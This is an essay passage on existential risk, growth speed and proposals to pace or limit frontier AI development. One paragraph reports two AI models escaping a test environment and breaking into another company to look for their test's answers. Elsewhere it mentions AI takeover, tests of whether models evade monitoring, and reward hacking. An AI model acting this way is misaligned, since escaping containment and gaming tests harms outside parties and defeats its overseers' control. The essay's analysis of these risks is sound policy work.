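It also matters whether the present has positive or negative value. Baum and colleagues point out that it could be negative if animals count, since people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many after miserable lives on factory farms. If each year of the present is worth −1, skipping one raises the total by 1, even if the end comes a year sooner.

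### Could faster growth make the future safer?

The dangers discussed so far arise at a particular point on the curve, but others depend on how long people spend in a risky situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces this distinction to Nick Bostrom. A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up with time. A transition risk comes from moving to a new state, for example by testing a dangerous technology for the first time.

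Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster progress across all technologies often reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. In the simplest case, the only risk is state risk, which builds up the longer humanity stays at a dangerous level of technology. If humanity needs 200 years to reach safety and faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, it has an 82% chance of survival. At twice the speed, it needs only 100 years and has a 90% chance. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the 0.1% annual risk would never end, and humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

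Faster progress can get humanity to safety sooner only if the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk could fall because richer people benefit less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. In their model, risk first rises as technology advances, then falls.

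They illustrate this with a simulation in which the risk today is 0.1% a year and peaks in about 25 years. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65% is not a forecast.

The falling risk depends on three assumptions:

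- Spending on safety can reduce risk faster than new technology increases it.
- Extra consumption loses its value quickly. A number called γ measures this. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and satisfaction approaches a ceiling. The model allows long-term survival only if γ is above 1.
- Whoever sets policy balances consumption against safety as well as possible, though they may care little about the distant future.

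The third assumption is demanding, because the simulation's equations imply that a century after the peak, people would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume in order to stay safe. Carl Shulman also objected, in a discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that the model has one decision-maker for the whole world. Rival countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of conquest, however rich they are. This is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, because companies and governments are competing to develop it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that if AI makes the decisions and its values become fixed before it learns that growth is dangerous, it may do too little about the danger.

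Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. In one of their examples, technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. Survival is then possible only if technology grows slowly. If AI laboratories double their pace while inspectors and courts keep working at the same speed, the situation is closer to this example than to one with ideal policy.

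Transition risk is also less favourable to speed. Let the yearly risk be proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Going twice as fast halves the time each stage takes, so the total risk of a stage is proportional to:

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, the speed of progress doesn't affect the total risk, but if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Better safety policy in response to faster progress could offset some of that increase.

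In a revised version of their work, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

The table shows how this works for a hypothetical stage of progress that takes a century at today's speed. The state risk is 0.1% a year, the transition risk is 0.05% a year at today's speed, and ζ is 2.

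| Speed compared with today | Total state risk | Total transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| Same | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| 1.4 times | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| Twice | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 times | 1% | 50% | 40% |

The last column is lower than the sum of the two risks because a catastrophe can happen only once. In this example, a modest acceleration slightly lowers the total risk, but a tenfold one is disastrous. Nobody has measured either kind of risk for AI well enough to say whether it is now developing faster or slower than the safest speed.

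### How much risk is growth worth?

Some growth might be worth having even if it increases the risk of extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He made up both risk figures he uses, to show how the trade-off works. People should go on using the AI until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

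The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person.

If γ is 1, the left-hand side rises with the natural logarithm of consumption and reaches 10 only when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is about one in three. If γ is 2, the left-hand side reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the chance of extinction by then is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side is 5, so people should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

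Jones also considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or makes consumption infinite. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting, with and without a doubling of life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | Infinite consumption | Also longer lives | Infinite consumption, future counts more | Also longer lives, future counts more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
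| 2 | 7% | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% | 1% | 91% |

If satisfaction has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does.

Giving future people more weight makes the gamble less attractive if AI only makes people richer, but far more attractive if AI also extends their lives. The 91% figure depends partly on birth rates staying the same, so that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. Someone who doesn't think that creating more people makes the world better can reject that figure. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people consider extinction much worse. He compares using AI only with never using it, which leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer.

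### Is this century unusually decisive?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) discusses two reasons to believe this. People may now be able to destroy themselves but not yet be wise enough, or spread widely enough through space, to be safe. Or they may soon invent technology that lets whoever is in power make their values permanent.

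He defines a time as influential if people can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources then. This depends partly on what they know, so a prehistoric hunter who could have changed all later history but had no way of knowing it would not count as influential.

MacAskill gives two arguments against the claim that now is the most influential time ever. First, if humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries and this one is like a random draw from them, the chance that it is the most influential is about 1 in 10,000. Evidence 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise that chance to only about 1%. Second, people's ability to shape the future has grown over time, so later generations will probably be more able to shape it than we are. He concludes that this century might well be unusually influential but is unlikely to be the most influential, and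 that people who want to help the distant future should generally invest their money. At 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds the definition ambiguous and criticises both arguments. Now is a very influential time if people can reduce a substantial risk of extinction and would have a vast future if they survived. The first argument therefore has the awkward consequence that anyone who starts out almost certain that now is not a very influential time must also be almost certain that at least one of those conditions is false. This century is also not much like a random draw, because everyone still lives on one planet and nuclear weapons are less than a hundred years old.

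Writing for Forethought in 2025, MacAskill estimated that the variance in the value of the future (a measure of how widely its possible values are spread) will fall by about a third this century. If three equally important coin tosses determined the future, this would be like learning the result of one of them. He expects most of the fall to come from events such as a global concentration of power or the first settlement of space, rather than from extinction or AI disempowering humanity.

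The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It is very high for a single century, since spreading the probability evenly over 10,000 centuries would give each one 0.01%. But it doesn't contradict his earlier view, because an event, like a coin toss, can settle a great deal without anyone being able to influence the result.

### Do most effects wash out?

Even in a decisive century, most of what people do may have no lasting effect. If a reform adds 1 unit of value in its first year and its effect fades by 1% a year, it adds about 100 units in total, whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a billion. A permanent gain of 1 unit a year would add a million units in a million years. There is some historical evidence that effects usually fade. Few institutions have kept their original values, and studies of persistence probably overstate how much of the past survives.

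People who hold this view often make an exception for extinction because it is irreversible. MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Even if none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change who lives here. If those other civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction might be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

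An AI takeover is even harder to treat as an exception, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who calls that a long-term disaster is judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill sees no good reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare, for example, a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who worries about an AI takeover but thinks all other effects wash out over time. It doesn't show that ordinary reforms last. To argue that they do, MacAskill relies on technologies that could make values permanent, so the wash-out objection remains strong against actions unconnected to them.

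### If far-future people count for less

Economists often discount the future, counting a benefit for less the later it comes. At 2% a year, well-being 1,000 years from now has about one 400-millionth of the weight of well-being today. In the invented 1,000-year future, this discounting changes the value of a one-year advancement that also brings the end a year sooner from −1 to about +5. People still get less well-being in total, and the value rises only because the good years come sooner and the lost time at the end hardly counts. Ord rejects this kind of discounting because he thinks people matter equally whenever they live.

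The case for growing quickly through a dangerous period can also depend on caring about later generations. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the ten-year leap raises the chance of catastrophe over the next 15 years from about 1.7% to 2.1%, because it brings the most dangerous years closer. People born later get most of the extra safety. Someone who cared only about people alive today might still want the leap, though for the higher income and perhaps the medical advances rather than for safety.

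## Can development be slowed, or the transition kept reversible?

Nobody has measured the safest speed for AI development, so pressing ahead is a gamble that may be irreversible. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed such choices, using examples like logging an ancient forest. They showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk should want more than a positive expected net benefit before taking an irreversible step. If the owners leave the forest standing, they can use what they learn in the meantime to decide whether to log it next year, which they can't do once it has been logged. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value.

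Suppose that building a technology now would bring a benefit of 100 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.3. Waiting would bring a loss of 5 but reveal which outcome to expect, so people could build the technology only if it would be beneficial.

value of acting now = 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

value of waiting = 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 5 = 65

Waiting is better by 55, even though acting now is a good bet on average.

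### What makes waiting less valuable

The example assumes that nobody else can act in the meantime. Suppose instead that a rival has a chance q of taking the same gamble while the first company waits, and that everyone shares the consequences. Waiting is then worth 65 − 60q, which is more than 10 unless q is above about 92%. But if the rival is careless and has an even chance of causing the disaster, its gamble is worth −50 on average. Waiting is then worth 65 − 120q, and the first company should act at once if q is above about 46%. Two companies that each think the other careless may both reach this conclusion, even if both would have preferred to wait.

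Delay can also lead to deaths that advanced AI might have prevented. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, but he still wants AI to slow down. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a thousand will find it hard to believe that a year's delay could cut it by that much, while someone who puts it at one in ten might accept a long delay.

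Waiting also helps only if people learn something from it. If waiting reveals the truth with probability k, and people otherwise go ahead on the old odds, waiting is worth 5 + 60k, which beats acting at once only if k is above about 8%. Waiting could miss even this seemingly low threshold, because some things can be learned only by building the systems. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued for releasing gradually stronger systems, so that society could learn from each one while the stakes were still low.

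In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. They had apparently concluded that it might hold the answers to their test, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI could hardly have learned this from much weaker models, but some of the harm fell on Hugging Face. Developers can keep learning about risks by building more capable models only while each step is reversible, and nobody knows in advance which step will be irreversible.

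### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but that is when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, planners could easily have designed cities around trams, but few of them foresaw suburbs where people would depend on cars.

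The dilemma is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's case for waiting, which is about waiting to build. That keeps a technology easy to steer, whereas waiting to regulate while companies go on building uses up the time when steering is easy. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, would bar several kinds of state AI law for three years while companies publish their safety plans and politicians consider what to do. In the following thirteen months, the best AI agents went from failing at nearly all paid freelance projects to completing a large share of them.

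Financial commitments also make AI companies harder to stop. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, about 80% of that in contracts it can't cancel. If the company stopped training new models, it would still have to pay for the computers.

Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily. This is a reason to distinguish slowing the transition from keeping it reversible and from choosing where it leads. A company that postpones a training run by six weeks delays the transition, but may then do what it had planned anyway. A working off switch makes AI easier to withdraw without slowing its development. A law that gives every citizen a share of the income from AI changes where the transition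 leads, and could be valuable even if nobody can stop or reverse the transition. Delay helps with reversibility and direction only if people use the extra time to work on them.

### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A conditional ban fits Arrow and Fisher's argument well, because it keeps the choice open until people know more. But the statement does not specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met, or who would stop a government that ignored the ban.

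Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want US law to ban superintelligence permanently. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and it would create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology, Common Dreams reports. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human cognitive performance, so it would probably cover AGI too. The agency could inspect American data centres but would have no power over foreign ones.

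### Proposals to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Those tools don't exist yet, so there is nothing to enforce. Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, but the signatories disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good, but signed on the grounds that having a plan is better than panicking.

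AI companies have shown some voluntary restraint, but not consistently. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly to employees' calls for a slowdown, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. In September OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models to concentrate on safety. But the leading companies also kept releasing more advanced models, according to a Washington Post report that ANI cites in *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

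Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation to slow frontier AI. He rejects a full pause because he thinks that powerful AI has large benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do. An agency would also block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, though Amodei suggests no numbers for these thresholds.

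The plan's most specific rule would bar a company, for 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to help develop the next one, except for safety work. It would slow development most when development was fastest. A company that produces a new model every 12 months might take up to 15, while one that produces a model every two months might take up to five. Sixty days could still be too short to find a hidden fault. Evidence from inside a company can be hard to interpret, and METR found several plausible readings of much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could extend the wait.

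Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is meant to improve security and did not follow an incident, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn criticism well before this plan. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that a company shapes to protect itself from competition. The rules in Amodei's plan would apply only to frontier companies, so they would put little burden on small ones, but expensive inspections could discourage newcomers from trying to catch up. Other critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz thinks even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are badly inadequate (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

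### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On the same day as Amodei's plan, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they reason that even AI that shared human values perfectly could escape human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand. The limits would rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one.

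Altman and Brockman add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, as Antena 3 reported in *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*. The new proposal does not specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules.

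To measure capability, they suggest combining perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, with other tests. The main difficulty, which Kaplan raised, is that loss doesn't reflect gains from later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家. A lower loss and a higher index are better.

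| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to score well without doing the intended task.

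Comparing loss across companies is also difficult. Loss is averaged over tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, which makes each token easier to predict, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Measuring loss per letter would correct for this, but OpenAI also calculates its loss on code that outsiders can't see.

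These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which OpenAI hasn't proposed. Computing power would not be an easy replacement, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, so a cap at that level would have missed them. Kaplan would combine capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a wait before a new model helps build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds another measure, the share of AI research that AI performs. Several measures would be harder for a company to game than one, but they would also make it harder for rivals to agree on what counts as a breach.

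### Who could enforce a slowdown?

The US and California governments could restrict AI development without waiting for a treaty. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would let the US commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". California's governor has recommended powers to order the shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap the computing power that companies use for AI that does AI research. Neither proposal is law yet. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state is well placed to act because its politicians broadly agree and the companies could not move all their researchers elsewhere within months.

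| Proposal | Main effect | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A ban until there is consensus and public support | Nobody named |
| Sanders and Casar | A permanent ban | A new US agency |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Preparation for a possible slowdown | Nobody yet |
| Amodei | Waits and safety thresholds | US regulators |
| Altman and Brockman | Rising limits on capability | The companies themselves |
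| Frontier Act | Suspension in an emergency | The US commerce secretary |
| California's recommendations | Shutdown orders and computing caps | The state government |

American laws would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough to Americans, because their fear of losing doesn't depend much on the measured gap.

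ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If that is right, an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies. For example, if American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. This is a good reason to think the United States could slow down somewhat on its own. It is a much weaker argument for a long halt, since Chinese companies could eventually catch up and go on without anyone to follow.

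The two countries might also agree to slow down together. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that neither government would welcome an economy that doubled every six months, because this would threaten whoever was in power. Each could make small promises, such as limiting the number of power stations it builds each year, and continue only if the other kept its word. Inspectors can count power stations and chip factories much more easily than they can detect researchers improving software on computers they already have.

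### Expiry dates and space claims

Even if people can't delay the transition for long, they can try to avoid making permanent commitments during it. Forethought recommends that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with temporary agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for lasting agreements started after five years, and those agreements came into force four years later. Since AI might squeeze decades of change into a few years, expiry could depend on the amount of computation done instead of the time elapsed.

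An expiry date on power works only if someone can enforce it. For about three centuries, Roman dictators had to step down within six months, but Sulla and later Caesar, backed by armies, held the office without that limit. Dependence can also make an expiry date ineffective. If AI runs the electricity grid and nobody else knows how, a parliament will renew the AI's authority every time. People would have to keep practising the work for parliament to be able to let that authority lapse.

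Space requires a stricter rule, because nobody can recall probes that have left the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever claimed much of it first might be too strong to evict when the claim expired. Forethought suggests requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Other restrictions could begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the Earth's. Governments might accept such rules easily now, because most don't expect space settlement soon and so have little to lose.

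### Divided power and long deliberation

Requiring several independent bodies to approve a permanent decision makes mistakes less likely. Suppose each of five bodies approves a bad proposal 20% of the time and a good one 80% of the time.

| Approval needed | Chance that a bad proposal passes | Chance that a good proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 20% | 80% |
| Three of five | 6% | 94% |
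| All five | 0.03% | 33% |

Three out of five is the best rule for most decisions. For a permanent one, unanimity may be better, because the bodies can reconsider a good proposal they rejected but can't undo a bad one they approved. Unanimity would be too slow in an emergency. The table's figures depend on the bodies making mistakes independently. If all five take advice from copies of the same AI, most of the protection could disappear.

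Dividing power too widely is also risky, because if many companies or countries can build superintelligence, there are more rivals who might not wait. Forethought suggests a compromise in which the lead is held either by one country, with power spread among several companies, or by a coalition of democracies. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use their place in the chip supply chain to bargain with whoever is ahead.

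Long public deliberation would give people time to discover what they want before they make permanent choices. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A similar rule could apply to global decisions about the legal rights of AI or the ownership of other star systems, with decades between the votes. But the debate would achieve little if AI wrote most of what voters read and steered them all towards one answer. It would also end early if a single group acted without waiting for the result.

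Somebody would have to stop that group, which brings back Hanson's worry that a body strong enough to prevent lock-in could impose its own. Forethought acknowledges that a single leading project could become autocratic. Promises to hand back power are hard to believe, for reasons Patell and Guest (2026) give in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that seems large today might do little to deter a country with overwhelming power, and an aggressive government might succeed a peaceful one. Both problems would apply to a world authority. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make abuse very difficult or impossible, which is safer than relying on punishment but may require technology that doesn't exist yet.

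A weaker international body would be less dangerous. Inspectors who could count chips and expose a secret data centre, but who had no army or powerful AI, could not rule the world. They also couldn't stop a determined government, so other countries would have to. This could work only while those countries were strong enough to act, so governments would need to set up the inspections before anyone had a decisive lead.
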